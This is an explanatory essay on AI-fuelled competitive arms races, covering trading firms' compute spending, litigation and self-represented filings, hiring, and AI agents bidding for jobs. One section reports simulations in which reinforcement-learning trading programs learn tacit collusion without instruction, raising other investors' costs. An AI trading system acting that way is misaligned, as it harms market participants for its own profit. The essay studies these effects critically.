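Economists call this a Red Queen race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) models investors who spend on computing power to get ahead of one another. In equilibrium they all spend equally and nobody gets ahead. Their spending also makes everyone's existing trading signals lose value sooner. A planner acting for all of them would stop the purely competitive spending unless it led to new discoveries.

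*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) models investment institutions that make no extra profit in total from adopting AI, yet cannot give it up, partly because their managers fear for their careers. In *Cognitive Debt*, Meng (2026) models the same pressure among workers. As average AI use rises, employers expect more output, and people who would rather rely on AI less have to keep up. These models are theoretical and don't measure how much actual AI spending results from such pressure.

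Rivals face the most pressure to invest when they are closely matched. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models a worker and an AI agent competing for the same task. In the model, the return to improving depends on the product of their chances of winning, which is 0.25 in an even contest and 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time.

### Entry and new contests

With r = 1, going from two equal rivals to ten raises total spending from half the prize to nine tenths. Fewer contestants can spend that much if they act in turn and see what earlier ones have spent. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that five to ten contestants then come very close to spending the whole prize. The earliest work on rent-seeking had assumed that the whole prize would be spent, and the paper suggests that later models found much less spending partly because everyone in them moved at once.

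In Corchón's model, people choose between entering the contest and doing useful work. If useful work pays $1 million, ten people enter for the $100 million prize, because each of the ten can then expect to keep $1 million after expenses. They spend a total of $90 million and give up useful work worth $10 million, so the total loss equals the prize. If a scarce skill limited the contest to two people, the loss would be $52 million. An AI system that supplies the skill to everyone therefore nearly doubles the waste, even if it makes nobody better at competing than the original two.

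A larger prize also attracts more spending. In Tullock's model, doubling the prize doubles total spending, so the share of the prize that is wasted stays the same. In the model with luck and rising costs, that share grows as well.

AI can also make contests worth starting that weren't before. Suppose someone holds $40,000 that another person could claim. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, each side would spend $10,000 and win half the time, so the claimant would expect to gain $10,000. If preparing the claim costs $15,000, the claimant won't start, and nothing is wasted. If AI cuts that cost to $1,000, the claim goes ahead and the two sides use up $21,000, even though neither has become better at arguing the case.

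*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) describes such a change in computer security. It models attack and defense as a Tullock contest in which the attacker must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. When that cost was high, attackers preferred conventional methods. Bono says it is now close to zero, so attackers use AI no matter how much the defender invests.

In Bono's model, equal investment in AI can favour the attacker, because the attacker's AI also weakens the defender's tools. Suppose that attacks succeed 20% of the time. If AI makes both sides' efforts three times as effective, the success rate stays at 20%. If the attacker's AI also halves the defender's gain in effectiveness, the rate rises to 27%. When the defender invests more, the attacker has more to undermine, and at moderate levels of defence this encourages the attacker to invest more too.

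Bono also argues that companies buy too much protection that just sends attackers to someone else, and share too little information about attacks. The argument is plausible, but it goes beyond the model, which has only one defender.

### The all-pay auction

As r grows without limit, Tullock's contest turns into an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender always wins and the losers get nothing back. No fixed amount is safe, because if a contestant were sure to spend $40 million, the rival could spend slightly more and take the prize. In equilibrium, two equal rivals each pick an amount at random, with every amount from nothing to $100 million equally likely. Each spends $50 million on average, so their average total equals the prize. In half of these contests, together they spend more than the prize is worth.

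Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, proved that two rivals together never spend more than the prize on average, however decisive the contest. Either could spend nothing, so neither will accept an expected loss. Earlier researchers had used the simple formula beyond its limit. At r = 3, it gives the rivals' combined spending as 150% of the prize.

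Millner and Pratt had tested that prediction in a laboratory in 1989, with a prize of $8. At r = 1, the players spent 56% of the prize, slightly more than the predicted 50%. At r = 3, they spent 84%, which Baye and colleagues showed to be consistent with the correct equilibrium. The players therefore spent more when the contest was more decisive, but far less than the faulty formula implied.

A decisive contest such as an all-pay auction is very wasteful when the contestants are equally able, but much less so when their abilities differ widely. If one contestant is nine times as productive as the other, the weaker one stays out eight times in nine. Total spending then averages only about $11 million, and the stronger contestant keeps about $89 million.

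### Does high-frequency trading fit?

As trading firms became faster, the typical profit from a price gap between the S&P 500 future and the fund stayed the same, as one would expect if their capabilities improved equally. How much firms spend to win these profits is unknown, but Tullock's model gives a rough idea of the possibilities.

Six firms win most of the races in London. If six evenly matched firms competed for the estimated $5 billion a year worldwide, they would spend about $4.2 billion at r = 1 and all of it at r = 1.2 or above.

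A single race is close to an all-pay auction, because the exchange almost always serves the first message to arrive, however small its lead. The contest to buy better equipment is probably less decisive. Firms have to buy it months or years ahead without knowing exactly what their rivals will build, and a slightly slower firm still wins some races. In the model, if one firm gained a large and lasting lead, spending would fall and the leader would take most of the prize. The firms in London are closely matched, so their contest looks more like one between equals, in which waste is high.

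### Side effects of the effort

Spending equals waste only if the effort has no other effects. Suppose each dollar spent by two equal rivals also produces 40 cents of benefit for other people, such as through useful research. Their $50 million then produces $20 million of benefit, and society loses $30 million. If both become ten times as productive, they still spend $50 million, but the benefit rises to $200 million and society gains $150 million. If the side effect is harmful, the harm grows tenfold instead.

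Effort may also add to the prize. In Corchón's equations, if each dollar of effort adds 50 cents to a prize that starts at $100 million, two equal rivals spend a total of $100 million instead of $50 million, and the prize grows to $150 million. They keep $50 million between them, the same as if their effort had added nothing. But if each dollar of effort adds more than a dollar, more effort makes the contestants richer as a group. *Search Contests* gives AI laboratories and drug companies as examples of competitors whose prize isn't fixed, since a better product earns more and several firms can profit at once.

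AI laboratories may also do much greater harm to others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, each dividing its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely if one of them succeeds. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each would expect success to leave it worse off. The main loss in this model is the danger the firms' effort creates, which a measure of spending would not include.

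Judging a contest costs money too. Suppose the rivals' $50 million pays for 100,000 pages of argument, and the judges spend $50 to read each page, or $5 million in all. If the rivals produce ten times as many pages for the same money, the judges' bill rises to $50 million, and the total cost of the contest rises from $55 million to $100 million. Research funders already face a growing load. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) reports that applications for the European Research Council's latest Starting Grants rose by 60.4% in a year, though this figure doesn't show how much of the rise is due to AI.

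Many contests exist to identify the best candidate, and AI may prevent them from doing so. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models admission to doctoral programmes. In the model, AI helps research assistants produce impressive work, but the number of places stays the same. More assistants earn good recommendations, so each recommendation is worth less, and the most able assistants become harder to recognise.

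*Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) examines when this kind of selection fails. Its contestants divide their time between creative work, which benefits from expertise, and routine work, which AI makes more productive for everyone. The judge sees only the overall result. While AI is weak, able contestants do more creative work and score higher. Once AI is strong enough, everyone relies on routine work and the judge can no longer tell from the scores who is able, so the contestants' effort is wasted even from the judge's point of view.

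Qiu and his co-authors tested the model on nearly 1,500 programs from Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions. They used a language model to count the creative and routine techniques in each program. Stronger contestants used about 50% more creative techniques but about the same number of routine ones, and scored roughly 4% higher. The competitions took place before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the data support the model's account of selection with weak AI but can't show whether selection collapses when AI is strong.

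## What changes when trading firms compete on AI as well as speed?

Large trading firms now compete to forecast prices as well as to react to them first. They train models on past trades, news and other data, such as satellite images, to find patterns that tend to come before a price change. Most of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most modern AI.

*The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* (McMurray, October 2026) collects the firms' descriptions of their own hardware. XTX Markets, a British firm, lists more than 25,000 GPUs, up from 20,000 in 2024. Jane Street lists "tens of thousands", and Hudson River Trading describes its GPU fleet as larger than those of most national laboratories. Citadel Securities apparently has no data centres of its own and rents Google's AI chips, which it says are four times as powerful as GPUs and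 30% cheaper. Firms have a reason to advertise their computers, because powerful hardware helps to attract staff.

Some firms are also building data centres. Jump Trading says it has three for research (Butcher, 2026, *Millennium & Point72 adding data centre expertise*), and Hudson River Trading has one inside a Norwegian mountain, cooled by water from a fjord. Jane Street is looking for another 100 to 200 megawatts of capacity to train models that predict asset prices, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 杨 in *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺*. Ron Minsky, its co-head of technology, expects the firm to have hundreds of thousands of GPUs before long.

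Jane Street has also agreed to pay Crusoe, a cloud-computing company, about $13 billion over five years, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe заключила крупнейшую за свою историю облачную сделку с Jane Street* (2026). That is $2.6 billion a year, more than half of the $5 billion that Aquilina and his co-authors estimated for speed races on all the world's stock exchanges. The firm must expect these computers to earn it far more than a few extra wins in those races would.

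### Why revenue measures neither rent nor waste

Trading firms' revenue has grown even faster than their computing. The figures below come from *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026), the trade publication Hedgeweek, and 星島日報's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026).

| Firm | Period | Trading revenue | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | 2025 | $39.6 billion | A Wall Street record |
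| Jane Street | January to mid-August 2026 | Over $40 billion | More than in all of 2025 |
| Hudson River Trading | April to June 2026 | $11.4 billion | Over four times the year before |
| Citadel Securities | January to September 2026 | Over $15 billion | More than in all of 2025 |

Jane Street reached its 2026 total despite losing about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade. It had invested in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bet heavily on AI companies, and had made losing bets of its own on Asian shares.

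The three firms together took in more than $60 billion in 2025, Hedgeweek reports, or 12 times the estimated prize in speed races. But much of this money did not come from beating other traders to the news. Jane Street's revenue includes gains on long-term investments, such as its early stake in the AI company Anthropic. All three firms also earn money by providing liquidity.

Suppose a firm takes in $10 billion. Of this, $3 billion is the rise in value of companies it partly owns, and $4 billion is what it must earn to keep providing liquidity. The other $3 billion comes from reaching profitable trades before its rivals, and only this part is rent. If the firm spends $1 billion on computers and staff to win that rent, the waste is at most $1 billion, and the remaining $2 billion is a transfer from other traders. The $10 billion total alone is not enough to work out the waste or the transfer.

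Revenue also depends on market conditions. Citadel Securities took in roughly $11.6 billion in the first half of 2026, about twice the $5.77 billion it took in during the first half of 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Citadel Securities’ Second-Quarter Trading Revenue Slumps 8.4%*, 2025). Reports attribute this year's record revenues mainly to volatile markets, which would have raised the firms' revenue even if their models had not improved.

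### Is better prediction different from better speed?

The fastest firms are already close to the physical limit on speed, but forecasting has no such limit nearby. Although many events are unpredictable, nobody knows how much of tomorrow's price change could be predicted with a better model, so a firm can always hope that more data and computing will help.

Forecasting also offers a larger prize than speed. A sniper can profit only from offers that are out of date, while a firm that knows what a price will be in an hour can profit from anyone who trades during that hour. Frequent batch auctions would do little to reduce this advantage, because with an auction every tenth of a second, a one-hour lead lasts for 36,000 auctions.

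Investors can benefit when liquidity providers are the ones with better forecasts. A provider that can predict where a price is heading takes less risk when it posts an offer, and competition may force it to charge less.

Whether society gains from a forecast depends largely on whether it is discovery or foreknowledge, in Hirshleifer's terms. A trading firm has foreknowledge if, on Tuesday, its model counts the cars in satellite pictures of a retailer's car parks and predicts the strong sales that the retailer will report on Thursday. The report will raise the retailer's shares from $50 to $53. The firm buys 1 million shares at an average of $51 and sells them on Thursday at $53, making $2 million before the $500,000 cost of the pictures and computing. The investors who sold on Tuesday miss out on the $2 million, and no shop opens or closes because the price moved two days early, so society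 is $500,000 poorer. If four firms each spend $500,000 and share the same trade, they use up the whole $2 million.

Now suppose the firm spends the $500,000 on a model that reads drivers' repair complaints, and learns that a carmaker's new battery fails after three years. Nobody at the carmaker had noticed. The firm borrows and sells the carmaker's shares, then buys them back after the price falls, again making $2 million at other investors' expense. But this time the falling price prompts the carmaker's managers to look for the cause. They cancel a planned $60 million factory that would have brought in only $40 million, so $500,000 of research saves society $20 million.

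The firm earns the same amount in both cases, so its profits give it no reason to prefer discovery.

Forecasts that look further ahead are more likely to be useful, even when the news would have come out anyway, because people have more time to act on them. Sen reports for Reuters that Jane Street holds some positions for weeks or months. That is far longer than any speed race, but a company may need years to plan and build a factory.

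### Trading programs that learn to hold back

So far, better technology has mostly made trading firms compete harder. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports the opposite effect in simulations of trading programs that used reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from rewards. The programs earned higher profits than competition would allow, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

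In each round, two programs know what a new asset is worth and choose how much of it to buy or sell. Some traders place random orders. Another group ignores information about the asset's worth, buying when the price is below its usual level and selling when it is above. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the programs' orders and the random ones, but can't tell them apart. The more the programs buy, the closer the price gets to the asset's true value and the less they earn on each share.

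For example, suppose an asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares the programs buy. The table leaves out the random orders.

| | Shares each program buys | Profit of each program | Gap left between price and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | $16,000 | $4 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | $18,000 | $6 |
| Only one holds back | 3,000 and 4,500 | $13,500 and $20,250 | $4.50 |

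The programs' combined earnings are highest when both hold back, but either could make an extra $2,250 in one round by buying more while the other holds back. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one that keeps trading firms spending on speed.

The programs in the study used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a score for every order size in every situation. A program usually chooses the order with the highest score, but sometimes tries one at random, less and less often as time passes. After each round, it updates the score of the order it used:

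new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)

The last term makes the program take account of how an order affects its later profits.

When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, the programs learned a price-trigger strategy. With so little random trading, an unusual price is a sign that the other program has stopped cooperating. Both programs then trade aggressively for a while, which lowers their profits. In the example, the program that stops cooperating gains $2,250 but loses $2,000 in each round of punishment, so two rounds more than wipe out the gain. The investors who ignore the news matter because they absorb the programs' orders, which keeps the price from moving too far against the programs.

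The programs also earned collusive profits in other conditions, through what Dou and his co-authors call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a large order earns $30 half the time and loses $10 the other half, for an average of $10, while a small order always earns $8. After a run of bad luck, the program's estimate of what the large order earns falls below $8. The program then stops using the large order, so it never learns that the large order is better on average. A run of good luck has no lasting effect, because the program keeps using the large order until the estimate returns to the average. Both programs therefore drift towards small orders, and each profits from the other's smaller orders even though neither has learned to punish the other.

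Both kinds of collusion made trading more expensive for others and left prices less informative and further from true values. Dou and his colleagues describe the study as a qualitative proof of concept, so the direction of these effects is more meaningful than their size. Remedies for the two kinds may conflict, because a drop in random trading strengthened collusion through price triggers but weakened the kind that arises from learning errors.

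In another experiment, each program could also choose how sophisticated its learning was. The programs often settled on simpler versions, even though one that upgraded alone could have earned more. This restraint could save firms some of the money they would otherwise spend outdoing each other's algorithms, but unlike restraint on speed, it would make other investors pay more.

Liquidity providers' programs may also learn to compete less aggressively. In simulations that Cont and Xiong report in *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), competing market makers that used a more advanced kind of reinforcement learning settled on spreads wider than competition would produce.

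### Would this happen in a real market?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the programs have no agreement and no intent. This matters legally because the law has traditionally looked for an agreement or communication between the parties, but it makes no difference to an investor who gets a worse price.

A more serious reason for doubt is that the programs' learning took between 20 million and 50 billion simulated rounds to settle down. At one round a second during American trading hours, 20 million rounds would take more than three years and 50 billion would take about 8,500. A real market would change long before then. The simulated assets also came from the same distribution in every round, and the programs always had each asset's exact value.

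Newer algorithms learn much faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested one in a simulation of two firms setting prices for goods. The algorithm could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or about two trading days at one round per second. In 36% of the simulations, the programs learned punishments strong enough to make undercutting unprofitable. But demand in this experiment was completely predictable, which makes cheating easier to detect than in a financial market. Firms can train their programs in simulations before using them, so learning time in the live market may not be the main obstacle to collusion.

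Dou and his co-authors gave both programs the same algorithm and settings. Real firms write their own algorithms and try hard to find weaknesses in their rivals', and a better algorithm could break up collusion that depends on learning errors. But the theory predicts more collusion when there are fewer informed traders, and only six firms win most of the races in London. Nasdaq also already uses reinforcement learning in an order type that American regulators have approved. The simulations are good evidence that collusion without communication is possible, but they can't show how common it is.

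### Language models as traders

Trading firms use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, mostly for research and office work. *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026) describes several systems that firms presented at a conference in October. At Bridgewater, a hedge fund firm, AI agents search a collection of more than 100 million documents and suggest questions to investigate, and investors decide which ones to pursue. The collection also supports AI-generated economic forecasts and investment signals.

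Citadel Securities uses AI to look for internal projects that are heading for trouble. In a test on past records, 18% of the apparently healthy projects it flagged ran into difficulty within three months, compared with 10% of those it didn't flag, so the warnings were informative but mostly false alarms. At Redding Ridge, part of the investment company Apollo, AI drafts a portfolio of 200 to 400 loans in minutes, which used to take two or three days. The draft is 80% to 90% complete, and portfolio managers finish it.

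*Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that human traders don't expect agents to replace them soon, citing the risk of agents going rogue and the value of human relationships. Neither reason is about whether an agent can make good trading decisions. The traders also have an interest in the answer, and agents already do much of the preparation for such decisions, so the traders' forecast may prove too cautious. HFT programs have sent orders without human approval for decades, but general-purpose agents that decide what to trade and why are still rare.

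A language model answers far too slowly to win a race measured in microseconds. It would have an advantage in slower trades that depend on reading, such as betting on whether a merger will go through based on a company's filings. Robinson's newsletter has reported that AI at the hedge fund Balyasny predicted merger outcomes more accurately than the market's odds. That record doesn't show that an agent could also manage risk and execute trades without supervision.

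If many firms relied on the same language model, they could make the same mistakes. Suppose ten traders each misjudge a share's value by about $1. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the average estimate is off by about 30 cents. If all ten use one model that misreads an announcement, the average is still off by about $1. Aldridge warns that market rules suited to independent errors may fail when traders' errors are shared.

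## Which contests outside finance work the same way?

To judge how closely another contest resembles the speed race, it helps to ask whether the prize is fixed, whether the effort produces anything useful, and who bears the cost.

### Lawsuits between well-funded opponents

A lawsuit over money divides a fixed sum. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026) that AI will not by default reduce the cost of winning one. AI makes motions and briefs cheaper to produce, but clients want a result, such as a good settlement, and the result often depends on whose lawyers did better work. If both sides use AI to do twice as much work, neither gains an advantage, and each needs twice as much work to get the same result.

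The main historical example is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. A party can demand far more than it needs, which forces its opponent to search and review everything. The opponent can respond by burying the important pages among thousands of useless ones.

Such tactics work because most cases settle, and the side with higher costs usually settles on worse terms. Suppose both sides expect a court to award $40,000, and a trial would cost the plaintiff $5,000 and the defendant $30,000. The plaintiff will accept anything above $35,000 and the defendant will pay anything up to $70,000, so splitting the difference gives a settlement of $52,500. If the plaintiff can add $20,000 to the defendant's costs by demanding more documents, the settlement rises to $62,500, although the plaintiff's case is no stronger.

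Computers can search digital files, which could have made discovery cheaper, but companies also had many more documents to search. Fortune 200 companies reported that their average cost per company for larger lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that parties handed over more than 1,000 pages for every page that appeared at trial. Both figures come from groups with an interest in limiting discovery, and Curl and his co-authors acknowledge that the evidence is too thin to show what effect digital documents had.

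More legal work can also help a judge reach the right answer. Curl and his colleagues doubt that this benefit always covers the cost, since a client can win by exhausting an opponent. They see less conflict in contract work, where lawyers can find terms that benefit both sides. Merger agreements grew from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016. Scholars disagree about whether the extra pages deal with real risks or are needed only because Americans sue so readily.

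Court records show some signs of a race between litigants since chatbots arrived. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) counted docket entries in American federal courts, which are the items a court logs as a case proceeds. In cases where both sides had lawyers, the average number in the first 180 days rose from 18.2 before ChatGPT to 22.5 in the second quarter of 2025. Shah and Levy warn of a possible arms race, but a docket entry can be a routine scheduling notice, and their counts don't show that one side's filings provoked the other's. The cases took about as long as before. Litigators interviewed for *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases* (Karp, 2026) say AI saves them time on documents but courts still set the schedule.

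Legal spending has risen too, mostly because lawyers charge more. According to Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, the largest American law firms' revenue grew by 13% in 2025 while their billable hours hardly changed. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* found that rates rose by 7.3% and demand grew by an average of 2.5%. It attributes the surge in demand to tariffs, trade wars and upheaval in the federal government.

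Higher rates are largely a transfer from clients to lawyers. Zhang and her colleagues, who work for a company that produces tests of legal AI, suggest that AI helps cheaper firms win work from the clients who care most about price, leaving the top firms with less price-sensitive clients whom they can charge more. Steady hours fit the argument that extra work absorbs the time AI saves, but it may also be that lawyers aren't saving much time yet.

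### People who had no lawyer

The case for AI in court is much stronger when one side previously had no help. In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, Arbel (2025) cites an estimate that Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved each year. He describes a housekeeper in New York whose employers promised her $600 a week and paid $300. After ten weeks they would owe her $3,000, but a lawyer for a common dispute costs roughly $2,750 to $6,370, so suing would make little sense. If AI lets her bring the claim herself for $100, she can recover the money.

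A worker's suit for $3,000 in unpaid wages only moves money from her employer to her. But employers who expect workers to sue have a reason to pay what they promised, and workers can then accept jobs without fearing they won't be paid. Suing over a valid claim is therefore productive.

AI could also help people sued by companies. More than 70% of defendants in debt collection cases lose because they never respond, according to Curl and his co-authors, even though many of the suits have no merit. Helping the weaker side may raise total spending, as in Tullock's model, but here it could also spare people from paying debts they don't owe.

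Shah and Levy found that, excluding prisoners' cases, the number of new federal civil cases involving Americans without lawyers rose from an average of 23,210 a year between 2005 and 2022 to 41,490 in the 2025 fiscal year. Their share of cases rose from about 11% to 16.8%. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where writing the first document is much of the work, and hardly appeared in patent law. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides did not fall, which suggests that many of the additional people without lawyers would not otherwise have sued.

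Researchers disagree about how much of the increase in self-representation AI caused. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites other possible causes, including rising household debt and federal agencies that have stopped bringing cases on people's behalf. Zhang and her colleagues compared ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts and found that self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases. That comparison helps rule out changes that affected everyone in a court district, but not household debt, which would mainly affect people outside prison.

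Signs of AI in the documents are more direct evidence. Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged only one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms were rare. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) reports signs of AI in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives a similar share for San Francisco, excluding debt collection cases. The Stanford researchers also found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings, so it is much more certain that AI use has risen than how common it now is.

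Civil cases in state courts had already risen 11%, from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. AI is unlikely to explain that increase. If AI was as rare in state complaints in 2023 as in federal ones, it was too rare to cause a rise of that size.

### Do the new claimants gain anything?

People without lawyers still win a judgment in fewer than 1% of the federal cases that end within 180 days. But settlements in these cases rose from about 390 a quarter before ChatGPT to more than 900 by mid-2025, while dismissals by a judge rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. That is roughly two and a half additional dismissals for each additional settlement. The records don't show how much the settlements were worth or whether the claims behind them were valid, so we can't tell whether the additional settlements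 justify the additional dismissals.

AI seems to make legal complaints look better without making them more successful. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints by people without lawyers in two large categories of federal cases. Complaints with signs of AI writing cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. They were also more likely to come from people who had not sued before in the sample. AI may not have caused the higher dismissal rate, because people whose claims are too weak to interest a lawyer may be more likely to use it. Some people who use AI do succeed. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) describes a father who used ChatGPT to prepare his filings in a custody dispute and won an order from a Supreme Court justice.

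Defendants bear part of the cost, whether or not the claim is valid. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) quotes a defence lawyer who estimates that employment cases against people without lawyers cost 10% to 15% more than usual, because the plaintiffs file many motions and demand larger settlements. In one extreme case, a judge ordered a plaintiff to pay about $66,000 for filings that included invented precedents. The defendants' lawyers had asked for more than $210,000.

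Courts also bear part of the burden. By mid-2025, the number of docket entries per court in the first 180 days of cases involving people without lawyers had risen by 158%. Congress fixes the number of federal judges, and current guidance bars them from using AI to draft opinions. Their workload may have grown by less than the number of entries, because many judges find AI-assisted filings easier to rule on, according to MIT Technology Review's *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026).

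Arbel expects overloaded courts to protect themselves by adjusting what he calls "legal thermostats". They might demand more evidence at the start of a case, or decide that small losses don't deserve a hearing. The housekeeper could then afford to sue, but the court might no longer hear claims like hers. Each person who files a weak claim adds slightly to the overload and has no reason to consider the harm to those who file later.

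### Job applications

A job vacancy is a fixed prize, since only one applicant can have it. But choosing among applicants is useful, because some would do the job much better than others. An application helps the employer choose only if good candidates can write a strong one more easily than weak candidates can.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them are well suited to it. A good covering letter takes a suited candidate one hour to write and the others four, and each applicant will spend up to two hours for a chance at the job. Only the suited candidates write good letters, so the employer can tell who they are. If AI cuts the time to five minutes for everybody, all 100 send a good letter. An employer who relies on the letters now picks a suited candidate only one time in five.

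The applicants together spend about eight hours on letters instead of 20, but the main loss is that the employer hires the wrong person. If a suited worker produces $10,000 more a year than an unsuited one, choosing blindly costs an average of $8,000 a year. In the speed race, the loss is the firms' spending itself.

In Qiu and colleagues' model, strong enough AI has the same effect. Competition also leads less able applicants to do more routine work than they would if they were the only applicant, which inflates their scores. But if the employer sets a task that needs enough creative work, able candidates still have an advantage, even when everyone has AI. Google, for example, is trying interviews in which software engineers repair a broken program with an AI assistant, and the interviewer judges how well they direct the assistant and check its work. The model doesn't show how close ordinary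 applications are to becoming useless.

### AI agents that bid for work

AI systems may also compete with one another for jobs. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a marketplace in which language models bid for small tasks. In each round, an agent either bids or trains to improve a skill. Clients can't observe skill, so the marketplace ranks bids by price and by a reputation based on past work. Under its main rule, an agent can match a rival with a 59% higher reputation by bidding half the rival's price.

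Eight language models and two simple programs competed for 100 rounds, with 16 jobs on offer in each. The model with the largest market share, GPT-OSS-120B, won jobs at an average of 55% of the client's budget and spent 3% of its rounds training. When the marketplace revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another more and trained less. When pay depended on the quality of the work, they trained more and clients were better off.

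Undercutting differs from the speed race because the client gets the benefit. If an agent does a $100 job for $55, the client keeps the other $45. Society loses only if low prices leave agents with no reason to improve, and clients can correct that by changing how they pay.

Some of what the agents do is still purely competitive. Instructing an agent to consider its own skills, rivals and long-term plan raised its market share to 1.5 times that of agents with standard instructions, but the agents' shares could not all rise if every agent received those instructions.

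One agent can also take many jobs at once, which a human freelancer can't. In a separate simulation with 100 agents that acted at random, allowing only one type of job divided the work very unequally, with a Gini coefficient of 0.70 (0 means equal shares, and a value close to 1 means one party has nearly everything). With 64 types of job, the coefficient fell to 0.24 because different agents could build reputations for different skills. These results show how a marketplace's rules can matter, but they are weak evidence of how well real agents would perform, because a formula determined the quality of the work in the main experiments.

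### Is every contest with AI an arms race?

In *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, an essay on his website, computer security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author list arms races in academic publishing, courts, open-source software, hiring, government purchasing and public comments on regulation. In each, people use more and more of the same technology to gain an edge that probably won't last. The essay concludes that "the house always wins", meaning that the companies selling AI profit whichever side is ahead.

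Public comments sometimes fit this description well. In 2017, broadband companies arranged for millions of fake comments to an American regulator, and a college student on the other side submitted millions of his own. The regulator could make only one decision, and the fake comments gave it no information about what the public wanted. But a small business that uses AI to explain how a rule would affect it may give the regulator information it lacked. By one 2025 estimate that the essay cites, AI helped write a fifth of the comments sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but the estimate doesn't separate useful comments from useless ones.

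Other items on the list are less like the speed race. A programmer who repairs a fault in open-source software helps everyone who uses it, and a second programmer can repair another fault. They compete mainly for the time of the volunteers who check their work. Suppliers bidding for a government contract compete for a fixed prize, but a lower bid saves taxpayers money. Rivals' growing use of AI therefore does not by itself show waste.

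The claim about the house is also too general. Jane Street's $13 billion deal with Crusoe supports it, since trading firms have to buy computing power to keep up. But the most successful model in the simulated job market is free to download, and AI companies can't charge much for an advantage that contestants can get free elsewhere. In the legal market, much of the recent gain has gone to law firms, although first-quarter figures in The Law Reporters' *Rising Expenses, AI Investments Offset Strong Demand and Billing Rate Growth* (2026) show spending on AI and other expenses cutting into their profits.

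### Which cases come closest?

The table ranks the contests from most to least like the speed race. The order is a judgement, because the available measurements differ too much to compare exactly.

| Contest | Is the prize fixed? | What extra effort can produce | Who else bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery battles between well-funded parties | Yes | Sometimes a more accurate ruling | Courts and people waiting for a hearing |
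| Mass-produced public comments | Yes | Almost nothing | Regulators and people with something to say |
| Job applications written by AI | The vacancy is, but the value of a good match isn't | Little once everyone's look alike | Employers and suited candidates |
| Contract negotiations | Partly | Terms that help both sides | Few outsiders |
| AI agents bidding for work | The number of jobs is | Lower prices and sometimes better work | Few outsiders |
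| Valid claims by people who had no lawyer | Yes, in each case | Promises and rights that people can rely on | Courts and other claimants |

Discovery battles in lawsuits come first because each side gains by outspending the other and much of the material they produce never reaches a judge. But a judge can refuse an excessive request or punish a party for making one, while an exchange's computer processes whichever order arrives first. The evidence on discovery is also weaker, because docket entries are a cruder measure of effort than the exchange messages that let Aquilina and his co-authors identify the losers of each race.

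The comparison fails for repairs to open-source software and for competition on price, because people outside the contest benefit. It also fails for valid legal claims, even though each lawsuit divides a fixed sum. A worker who recovers unpaid wages takes money the employer had no right to keep, whereas a liquidity provider who loses to a sniper has usually done nothing wrong and was only a few microseconds late in updating a price.

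## Does it help if each AI does exactly what its user wants?

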